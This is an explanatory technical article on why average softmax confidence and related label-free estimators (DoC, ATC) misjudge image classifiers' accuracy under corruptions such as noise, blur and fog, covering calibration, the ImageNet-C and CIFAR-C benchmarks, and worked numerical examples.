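# Why softmax confidence misjudges accuracy as image corruption builds up over test batches

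## Estimating accuracy without labels

An image classifier, usually a neural network, assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes and outputs a probability for that class, called the softmax confidence. The average confidence over a set of pictures is a popular estimate of accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly, because nobody has to label the pictures. The estimate can be close on pictures like those in the training data. Noise, blur, frost on the lens and other corruptions tend to lower accuracy more than they lower confidence, so the estimate is then too high.

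The owner of a classifier measures its accuracy on a labelled test set before using it, but the images that arrive afterwards come in unlabelled batches and may look different. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, give the example of an X-ray classifier that a practitioner wants to run on data from a new hospital. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the example of driving in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, where night, rain and odd traffic all change the input and labelling data from every setting costs too much. Owners can periodically label a sample of the incoming data, but Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, call this slow and resource-intensive. Owners could instead assume that the old accuracy still holds, but for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Guillory and colleagues found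 that this assumption missed the true accuracy on artificially altered images by 33 percentage points on average.

### From logits to softmax confidence

For each image, the last layer of the network outputs one number per class, called a logit. A logit can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{z_l}}$$

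The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the logits for a picture are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "cat" with a softmax confidence of 0.844. If blur lowers the cat logit from 3 to 2, the prediction stays the same and the confidence falls to 0.665. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so a picture of a dog with the original three logits would also get a confidence of 0.844.

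In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using low softmax confidence to flag predictions that are probably wrong and inputs that are unlike the training data. This worked well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. But the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax value is misleading when read on its own as a degree of confidence.

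The two findings are compatible because a detector depends only on the order of the confidences, while an accuracy estimate depends on their level. Halving every confidence would not affect the detector, but it would halve the average confidence, which is used as the accuracy estimate. Xie and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with using this average to estimate test accuracy, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 experiments were about sorting individual inputs. Its use for estimating accuracy came later, and by 2021 Guillory and colleagues were treating it as the baseline for other methods to beat. The estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the new images, so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

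### Three estimates from the same outputs

Average confidence (AC) is the plain mean. For a batch of $n$ images with softmax confidences $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

AC minus the true accuracy is the confidence gap, which is positive when the estimate is too high.

Difference of confidences (DoC) also uses a set of labelled clean images, on which the owner knows the accuracy $A_{\text{clean}}$. It takes that accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the clean images and the new ones:

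$$\mathrm{DoC}=A_{\text{clean}}-\left(\mathrm{AC}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{AC}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Rearranged, the formula is $\mathrm{AC}_{\text{test}}$ minus the confidence gap on clean images. DoC is therefore exact if corruption leaves the gap unchanged, and otherwise its error equals the amount corruption adds to the gap. Guillory and colleagues, who introduced the method, use "DoC" for the difference in confidence alone, which they use as an input to a regression, and call the formula above "DoC-Feat". Later work, including that of Deng and colleagues, uses "DoC" for the estimate itself.

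Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts images instead of averaging over them. It comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. On the labelled clean images one picks a threshold $t$ such that the share of images with a confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy. The estimate for a new batch is the share of its images above the same threshold:

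$$\mathrm{ATC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c_i>t]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The images above the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier gets right; only the two shares have to match.

An invented example shows how far the three estimates can differ. Ten labelled clean images have confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.60, and the classifier gets eight of them right. Clean accuracy is 0.80 and average confidence (AC) is 0.86. Eight of the ten confidences are above a threshold of 0.70, which matches the clean accuracy, as ATC requires. A corrupted batch has confidences 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. Only two of its five predictions are correct, so its true accuracy is 0.40, but the classifier's owner doesn't know this.

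| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.45) / 5 | 0.72 | 32 |
| DoC | 0.80 − (0.86 − 0.72) | 0.66 | 26 |
| ATC | 3 of 5 confidences above 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 |

Confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.72, while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.40. DoC corrects only the 6 points of overconfidence already present on clean images. An ATC threshold of 0.80 would have given the correct estimate of 0.40 on this batch, but finding that threshold requires labels. ATC therefore depends on the threshold set on clean images staying about right.

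To compare estimates over many test sets, researchers use the mean absolute error (MAE). With $m$ test sets, estimates $\hat{A}_k$ and true accuracies $A_k$,

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\hat{A}_k-A_k\right|$$

usually in percentage points. Garg and colleagues report an MAE for AC of 16.5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 24.6 on corrupted ImageNet images, using the raw softmax outputs of a DenseNet, a common type of image network. Guillory and colleagues, averaging over a range of ImageNet models and a different selection of corruptions, got only 7.6 points for the same estimator. An MAE belongs to a particular set of models and images as much as to a method. It also hides direction, since an estimate that is 10 points too high on one set and 10 too low on the next has the same MAE as one that is always 10 too high. And on small batches some of it is chance. With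 64 independent images and a classifier that is right half the time, the share of correct predictions has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so even an estimator that knew the long-run accuracy exactly would miss by several points on a typical batch.

Refining these formulas cannot make them work for every shift. Two corruptions may produce the same confidences but different accuracies, and AC, DoC and ATC then return the same accuracy estimates for both. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with full knowledge of the labelled source data and the distribution of the new images, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only under assumptions about the shift that specify how labels depend on the new images. Every accuracy estimate therefore relies on such an assumption, even if it is unstated. In their example, the same data fit both a shift that preserves the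 relation between input and label and a shift that changes the mix of classes. The classifier's error differs between the two, so a method that estimates it correctly for one shift will be wrong for the other.

### The corruption benchmarks

Checking an accuracy estimate still requires labels, and the standard way to get labelled, corrupted images is to corrupt a labelled test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this to the ImageNet validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption from four families, each at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted copies of the full validation set.

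| Family | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, patterned windows, a camera moving fast or rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice crystals on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, compression |

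CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each test set has 10,000 images, which *AugMix* (2019) describes as 32 by 32 pixels. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that ImageNet-C has 50,000 images for each corruption type and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, and supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning.

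The data release *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) has a single label file for all the corrupted versions, so a frog is still labeled a frog at severity 5, the highest level. However, *SwordBench* (2026) leaves severity 5 of ImageNet-C out of its tests on the grounds that the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Part of the accuracy loss at this level may therefore come from missing information that no classifier could recover.

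Severity levels are also not comparable across corruption types. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran one network on all of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The network misclassified 9.3% of the images with altered brightness and 72.9% of those with impulse noise.

### How shift builds up in a stream

A stream is a sequence of unlabelled test batches. A fixed model keeps its trained parameters throughout the stream. An adapting model updates its parameters on the batches as they arrive, which is called test-time adaptation. Shift can build up in several ways, which affect the two kinds of model differently.

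The simplest kind of build-up is rising severity, as when fog thickens or a sensor gets noisier. Wang and colleagues built a gradual stream from CIFAR-10-C in which each corruption type climbs from severity 1 to 5 and returns to 1 before the next type begins. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses the same pattern. A fixed model's accuracy falls as the images get worse and recovers as they improve. Wang and colleagues' fixed network averaged 24.8% error over the whole gradual stream, compared with 43.5% when every image was at severity 5.

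Corruptions can also build up on a single image, as when a camera is both out of focus and dusty. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image, one after the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Over the stream, one corruption fades as another grows. Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-50, a standard network, on each combination, then chose paths along which it stays close to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%. The type of corruption therefore keeps changing while the difficulty stays nearly constant, so if a model gets steadily worse on CCC, the cause is its updates rather than harder images. *RDumb++* (2026) also used the benchmark, testing on nine CCC streams of a million images each.

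The most common test stream strings the 15 corruption types together, all at severity 5, so the images do not get progressively worse. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) gives the usual order, from Gaussian noise through the blurs and the weather types to JPEG compression, with an abrupt change between types. The order does not affect the error of a fixed model that classifies each image separately. But by the time an adapting model reaches the JPEG images, fourteen earlier corruptions have altered its parameters, and its mistakes on those corruptions can accumulate there. In the CIFAR-100-C stream of Wang and colleagues, a fixed network misclassified 73.0% of the images with Gaussian noise, at the start, and 41.2% of the JPEG images, at the end. With Tent, a widely used adaptation method, the same network misclassified 37.2% at the start and 90.4% at the end.

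## When average confidence equals accuracy

Average confidence equals accuracy if a classifier is calibrated on the images it is given. The two can also match by chance, when overconfidence on some images offsets underconfidence on others, but this balance may not hold if the images change.

### Calibration and its error

Let $S$ be the softmax confidence of a prediction, and let $C$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. A classifier is calibrated on a distribution of images if

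$$P(C=1\mid S=s)=s\quad\text{for every confidence } s.$$

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this definition with a stricter one, which requires the probabilities of all the classes to match how often each class occurs. Average confidence (AC) uses only the largest probability, so it needs only the weaker definition. Under both definitions, calibration depends on the distribution of images, so a classifier may be calibrated on clean photographs and overconfident on blurred copies of them.

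Few images share exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort them into $M$ bins by confidence. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ images, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\right|$$

The ECE depends on the bins, and splitting a bin can raise it but never lower it. Most researchers use bins of equal width, but Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) used 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. Chance also adds a little error, so they measured a calibration error of about 0.006 even on simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction.

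The confidence gap is the same sum without the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{AC}-\text{accuracy}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\right)$$

This holds because weighting each bin's averages by its size gives back the overall averages. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so the size of the gap is at most the ECE. The two are equal if every bin's error has the same sign. An ECE of 0.04 therefore means that AC is within 4 points of the accuracy on those images. With an ECE of 0.20, AC can be off by anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

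Suppose half the images have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7. AC and accuracy are both 0.75, so the gap is 0, but the ECE is 0.1. Now suppose the images get harder, so that only a fifth of them have a confidence of 0.9, while the accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. AC falls to 0.66 and accuracy to 0.72, so AC is now 6 points too low. If the classifier were calibrated, AC would still equal accuracy after this change.

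### What calibration guarantees

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that AC is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the new images. A prediction with confidence $s$ then has a chance $s$ of being correct, and averaging over all predictions gives

$$\text{accuracy}=E\left[P(C=1\mid S)\right]=E[S]$$

Average confidence (AC) is also provably consistent, meaning that it converges on the true accuracy as the number of images grows. For $n$ independent images, its variance is at most $1/(4n)$. This convergence depends on the classifier being calibrated on the new images, which its owner cannot check without labels.

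For a calibrated classifier, the confidences also indicate how far the accuracy of a batch is likely to stray from AC. Each prediction is like the toss of a coin with its own probability of success, $c_i$. If the tosses are independent, the number of successes follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the batch's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(1-c_i)}$$

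For a batch of 64 images, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.5, the average confidence (AC) is 0.70. The standard deviation of the batch accuracy is 0.052, so a 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. Kivimäki and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated calibrated predictions in batches of 100 to 500, and roughly 95% of the intervals contained the batch's true accuracy.

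The intervals don't protect against miscalibration, because they are computed from the same confidences as the estimate. If all 64 images have a confidence of 0.90 but the classifier is right only 60% of the time, the interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.97. Overconfidence shifts the interval away from the true accuracy and also narrows it.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect calibration by training seven standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, to separate two classes of points in a plane. They then raised the share of hard points from 20% to 60%, without changing how the label depends on position, and estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 points at each stage. They used both the raw confidences and confidences adjusted to match the accuracy on held-out data with the original mix. When the ideal boundary between the classes was a straight line, the adjustment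 cut the average calibration error from 0.039 to 0.009 and the average error of AC from 2.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Chance variation in a 500-point batch accounts for about one percentage point of the remaining error.

Across all classifiers and stages, the correlation between AC's error and the calibration error (ECE) was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for a curved one with adjusted confidences, and 0.58 and 0.92 with raw ones. Some correlation is expected because AC's error can't exceed the ECE, and in the curved case the largest errors came from two classifiers too simple for the task. One was logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries. Its adjusted confidences had an ECE of just 0.001 on the original mix. At the hardest mix, its accuracy was 51.8%, its ECE was 0.272 and AC was off by 26.8 points, so nearly all of the miscalibration was in one direction. A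 random forest on the same points had an ECE of 0.041, but AC was off by only 1.5 points, not much more than chance would produce, because its calibration errors largely cancelled.

These were synthetic points with two classes, so the results are little guide to how large the error would be on corrupted photographs. But the logistic regression had a huge error later despite almost perfect calibration on the original data, and the same could happen with images. In earlier image studies, Guillory and colleagues found that calibrating a network on clean data made the AC estimate worse, while Garg and colleagues found that it improved nearly every estimate they tried. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that neither group reported calibration errors, so readers cannot tell whether the adjustment had made the networks better calibrated on the shifted images.

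### Bias and sampling noise

AC can miss on a single batch because of bias, a gap that persists from batch to batch, or because of chance. If the long-run accuracy is 0.7, the accuracy of a batch of 64 independent images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{64}}\approx 0.057$$

Averaging over 100 independent batches divides the standard error by ten, to about 0.006, but does not reduce bias. Suppose AC averages 0.80 while accuracy is 0.70. With one batch, the true value is within the margin of two standard errors, which is about 0.11, but with 100 batches the margin shrinks to about 0.01 and the true value is far outside it. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, falls only from 0.115 to 0.100. An owner who plots the running average of AC sees the line get steadier and may mistake this for a sign that the estimate is accurate.

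The calculation also requires the images to be independent, but images in a stream often aren't. Camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so 64 of them may carry little more information than one. The standard error above is then too small.

Kivimäki and colleagues require, at minimum, that an estimator's average error be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. In their straight-boundary test, most of the classifiers lost 3 points of accuracy in total, and AC with adjusted confidences was typically off by about 1 point, so it met this standard. With batches of 64 instead of 500, chance alone would have produced an average error of nearly 3 points, and the decline would have been hard to see in any one batch.

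### The assumptions behind DoC and ATC

Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that the gap between average confidence (AC) and accuracy is the same on new images as on clean ones. If the gap is $g_{\text{clean}}$ on clean images and $g_{\text{test}}$ on new ones, AC misestimates accuracy by $g_{\text{test}}$ and DoC by $g_{\text{test}}-g_{\text{clean}}$. DoC is therefore more accurate when the two gaps have the same sign and the clean gap is less than twice the new one in size. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on clean images, DoC equals AC and doesn't correct for any overconfidence that develops later.

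DoC can improve on AC even when existing overconfidence or underconfidence shrinks. If the gap falls from 6 points to 4, AC is off by 4 points and DoC by only 2. The condition Kivimäki and colleagues give, that DoC improves on AC only if existing overconfidence or underconfidence gets worse, is therefore too strict. Some of their measurements of DoC are also hard to reconcile with the formula. With no shift, the subtraction should remove nearly all of the bias, yet they report an average error of 8.5 points for one classifier with raw confidences, more than twice the error of AC.

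Average thresholded confidence (ATC) treats every image above its threshold $t$ as correct and every other image as wrong. Its error is therefore the share of wrong predictions above the threshold minus the share of correct ones below it:

$$\mathrm{ATC}-\text{accuracy}=P(S>t,\ C=0)-P(S\le t,\ C=1)$$

The two shares are equal on the clean images, and ATC remains exact if they are still equal on the new ones.

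Calibrated predictions do not ensure that average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions above a confidence threshold, is accurate after a shift. In a simulation with calibrated predictions, Kivimäki and colleagues drew 90% of the original predictions from a high-confidence group, then gradually lowered that share to 80%. Average confidence (AC) continued to match accuracy on average, while ATC underestimated it by more and more. The parameters they list imply a threshold of about 0.80. After the full shift, about 81% of predictions are above it, while accuracy is about 84%. About half of the medium-confidence predictions added by the shift are correct, but most fall below the threshold, so ATC counts them as wrong.

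ATC also fails if the confidences take only a few distinct values, because there may be no threshold that matches the clean accuracy. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose confidence is the share of votes among a few similar examples, ATC's estimate was off by 22 points before any shift. Neural networks output much finer scores, though they are often poorly calibrated. In tests mostly on neural image classifiers, Garg and colleagues found ATC more accurate than AC and DoC, but they also describe a case in which it is biased.

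### Why no estimate works for every shift

Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" for all of 100 unlabelled pictures that are so blurred that cats and dogs look alike. Of these pictures, 80 might show cats, or only 40. The pixels would be the same in both cases, and so would the logits, the confidences and anything else computed from the pictures. Any estimator would therefore return the same number, although the accuracy would be 0.80 in one case and 0.40 in the other. An estimate of 0.60 has the smallest worst-case error, but it is off by 20 percentage points in both cases.

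Garg and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every accuracy estimate needs an assumption about the shift. If the labelled clean data and the unlabelled new images together determine how probable each class is for each new image, the accuracy of any classifier follows by averaging. If instead two different sets of class probabilities fit the data equally well, some images must have a class that is more probable under the first set than under the second. A classifier that predicts this class on those images, and makes the same predictions as before elsewhere, can have different accuracies under the two sets, so the data cannot determine its accuracy. The proof that AC is unbiased does not contradict this, because it assumes calibration on the new images, which is itself an assumption about their labels.

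Corruption benchmarks blur a picture of a frog without changing its label, but the estimator has only the blurred picture. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. Labelled data can then reveal the accuracy on new images, provided that it contains images of the same kind. A collection of sharp photographs doesn't show how often a particular green smear is a frog. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that confidence-based estimates may be inaccurate on inputs unlike the training data, and recommend monitoring the inputs as well. They also advise against such estimates wherever the relation between input and label may change, because that change can't be reliably detected without labels.

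### Ranking and level

An owner who only wants to send the most doubtful images to a person for checking needs the confidences to rank predictions well, but doesn't need their level to be accurate. The same is true for some alarms. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on CIFAR-10 was an AUROC.

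Replacing every confidence with its square root doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but the average confidence rises. For example, confidences of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49 become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which raises their average from 0.65 to 0.80. ATC would be unaffected if the owner refitted its threshold on the clean images, because the same images would be above it. Conversely, a classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

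Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured both properties on clean and corrupted images. They used a small convolutional network and a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the 15 standard corruption types and all five severities.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, clean → corrupted | AUROC, clean → corrupted | ECE, clean → corrupted |
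|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 72.8% | 93.7% → 86.5% | 0.03 → 0.16 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% → 47.4% | 87.4% → 80.8% | 0.06 → 0.19 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.8% → 93.2% | 94.9% → 92.8% | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 91.6% → 77.0% | 90.3% → 87.3% | 0.06 → 0.17 |

Corruption made confidence somewhat less reliable for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and much less accurate as an estimate of accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network still gave a correct prediction higher confidence than a wrong one 86.5% of the time (its AUROC), although its expected calibration error (ECE) was about five times as high as on clean images. The transformer's AUROC fell by only 2 to 3 points.

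Even so, filtering predictions by confidence is much less safe than before, because corruption produces many more errors. AUROC does not reflect this increase, so Jaeger and colleagues prefer to average the error rate of the kept predictions over all possible confidence cut-offs. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this average rose from 0.6% to 9.3%. They also tried more elaborate confidence scores, some with dedicated training, but none beat softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts.

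Even rounding can damage the confidence ranking while barely changing average confidence. Computers usually store softmax outputs as 32-bit numbers, which rounds many values very close to 1 to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that the resulting ties lowered the transformer's AUROC on clean CIFAR-10 images to 85.9%, compared with 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic. This rounding changes the average confidence by less than a millionth.

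Comparing the confidence of two models requires scores at comparable levels, as well as scores that rank each model's own predictions well. In *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined an image classifier with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and had to decide how to weight them. Entropy, a common measure of certainty, is low when the probability is concentrated on a few classes. The two models had different typical entropies, so weighting by entropy favoured whichever model had lower values overall. Softmax confidence was more comparable between the models. When the models disagreed, it also correlated more strongly with the loss on the true label.

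Training methods that improve calibration can make the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues tested several of them on clean images. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered a ResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.4%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 86.2%. Focal loss, which gives easy images less weight, did not have this effect. On CIFAR-100 it cut another network's ECE from 0.080 to 0.014 while the AUROC stayed at about 86%. Zhu and colleagues argue that such methods do damage because they lower confidence on all images, including those the network classifies easily, and so erase information about which images are hard.

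They also split the error of a confidence score into a part due to miscalibration, a part due to giving the same score to images of different difficulty, and a part that no score can remove. If the classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.7 has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the images and a 0.5 chance on the rest, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome is 0.21. Miscalibration contributes none of this, giving both halves the same score contributes 0.04, and the remaining 0.17 is unavoidable. Scoring the easy half 0.9 and the hard half 0.5 would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.74 but leave the average confidence at 0.7.

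## Why corruption separates confidence from accuracy

During training, a classifier learns how strongly each visual feature indicates each class. Corruption can weaken that connection, so a feature that almost guaranteed "cat" in clean images is much weaker evidence in noisy ones. A network that still gives that feature as much weight will be overconfident.

### A two-class example

A model with two classes and one feature is simple enough to calculate exactly. Suppose the classes are equally common and the network reduces each image to a single number $x$. For images of the first class, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. For the second class the mean is −1. The classifier predicts the first class if $x$ is positive and the second if it is negative. By Bayes' rule, the prediction is correct with probability

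$$c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x|}}$$

which is the sigmoid function of $2|x|$. A softmax over the logits $x$ and $-x$ gives the same number. At $x=0.2$ it is 0.60, and at $x=2$ it is 0.98. If the classifier outputs this probability as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on clean images, and average confidence (AC) and accuracy are both 0.841.

When a corruption raises the standard deviation of the noise to 2 and then 3 without moving the class means, accuracy falls to 0.691 and then 0.631, because noise carries more images across zero to the wrong side. AC rises to 0.885 and then 0.915, because the noise pushes values away from zero in both directions and the classifier's confidence grows with distance from zero. An image with $x=2$ still gets a confidence of 0.98, but such a prediction is now right only 73% of the time at a standard deviation of 2, and 61% at 3. No other decision rule would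 get more images right, since a positive $x$ still favours the first class.

If the class means are $\pm m$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the correct probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2m|x|/s^2}}$$

The classifier could output this by dividing its logits by a temperature, $T=s^2/m$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence without changing any prediction. In the noise example, $m$ stays at 1, so the required temperature equals the noise variance, which is 1, then 4, then 9. More generally, AC is too high when the required temperature is above 1 and too low when it is below 1.

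| Change to the feature | Mean, noise | Accuracy | AC and DoC | ATC | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 1, 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1 |
| Noise doubled | 1, 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 4 |
| Noise tripled | 1, 3 | 0.631 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 9 |
| Mean halved | 0.5, 1 | 0.691 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 2 |
| Mean and noise variance halved | 0.5, 0.71 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 1 |
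| Whole feature halved | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.684 | 0.5 |

Difference of confidences (DoC) gives the same estimate as average confidence (AC) throughout, because the classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy on clean images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) does no better against noise. Its threshold is set at 0.658 because 84.1% of clean images have confidence above that value, which matches the classifier's accuracy on them. Tripling the noise raises that share to 91.8%, so ATC's accuracy estimate rises while actual accuracy drops by 21 points.

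Halving the whole feature, as a loss of contrast might, has the opposite effect. Every $x$ keeps its sign, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change, but the values lie closer to zero and AC falls to 0.735, almost 11 points below the accuracy. Halving only the class means, as a blur might, lowers AC by less than 5 points and accuracy by 15. If the noise variance halves as well, AC matches accuracy exactly. Whether AC is too high or too low therefore depends on how the corruption changes the feature.

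These numbers illustrate a mechanism and were not measured on any network. Nobody has shown that contrast or blur affects a real network's features this simply, and losing contrast does lower a real network's accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.7% to 75.0%. The noise rows do match one experimental finding, from *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), that confidence was most inflated under noise.

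### Confidence learned on clean images

Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct labels of its training images. If those images are clean, training doesn't teach the network how reliable its features are under noise. When a noisy image and a clean one produce the same features, the final layer must give them the same confidence, even if those features are far less reliable in noisy images.

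This can happen even though the corruption never changes an image's label. Noise moves more images of the second class to $x=2$, so the first class makes up a smaller share of the images with that value. This changes the relation between the feature and the label.

An early experiment showed that confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence in a picture. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, multiplied the pixel values of one ImageNet photograph by a constant and ran it through the VGG-16 network. The softmax confidence was 0.925 for the original, 0.879 at 0.7 times the brightness and 0.969 at 1.3 times. In their tests on handwritten digits, confidence stayed high even under strong distortion. It did fall as JPEG compression got stronger. The paper's curves plot confidence relative to its value on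 clean images and leave out accuracy, so they do not show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy became.

Subramanya and colleagues argue that increasing the input's magnitude always increases the logits' magnitude, and therefore the confidence. This is strictly true only for networks whose layers have no bias terms. Most networks have them, so their confidence only tends to rise with input magnitude.

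Confidence may be wrong after a shift because of the mismatch between old evidence and new noise. Whether it is too high or too low depends on how the features respond to the corruption, and researchers have described two opposite responses.

### Growing confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

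*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks to prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost every direction leading away from the origin. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays within one linear region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate then pulls away from the others. For example, if the two largest logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha+3$, with the rest far below, then at $\alpha=5$ they are 10 and 8, and the confidence is about 0.88. At $\alpha=10$ they are 20 and 13, and the confidence is above 0.999. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical rates within a region.

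To test this, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by larger and larger factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because their values exceeded the permitted range. Even after the researchers forced the values back into range, the CIFAR-10 network was over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

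It is much less clear whether any of this applies to fog or blur. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum, so a camera cannot produce an input that grows without limit, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They also found lower confidence on smoothed noise without enlargement than on ordinary test pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.949 on test pictures to 0.825 on the noise, which is still far too high for images with no content. The digit network's fell from 0.991 to 0.463.

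### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that confidence more often falls as inputs become less like the training data. They found that a network's outputs tend to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network couldn't see its inputs. For an ordinary classifier, this is the proportion of each class in the training set. A CIFAR-10 network, trained on equal numbers of ten classes, would drift towards 10% for each.

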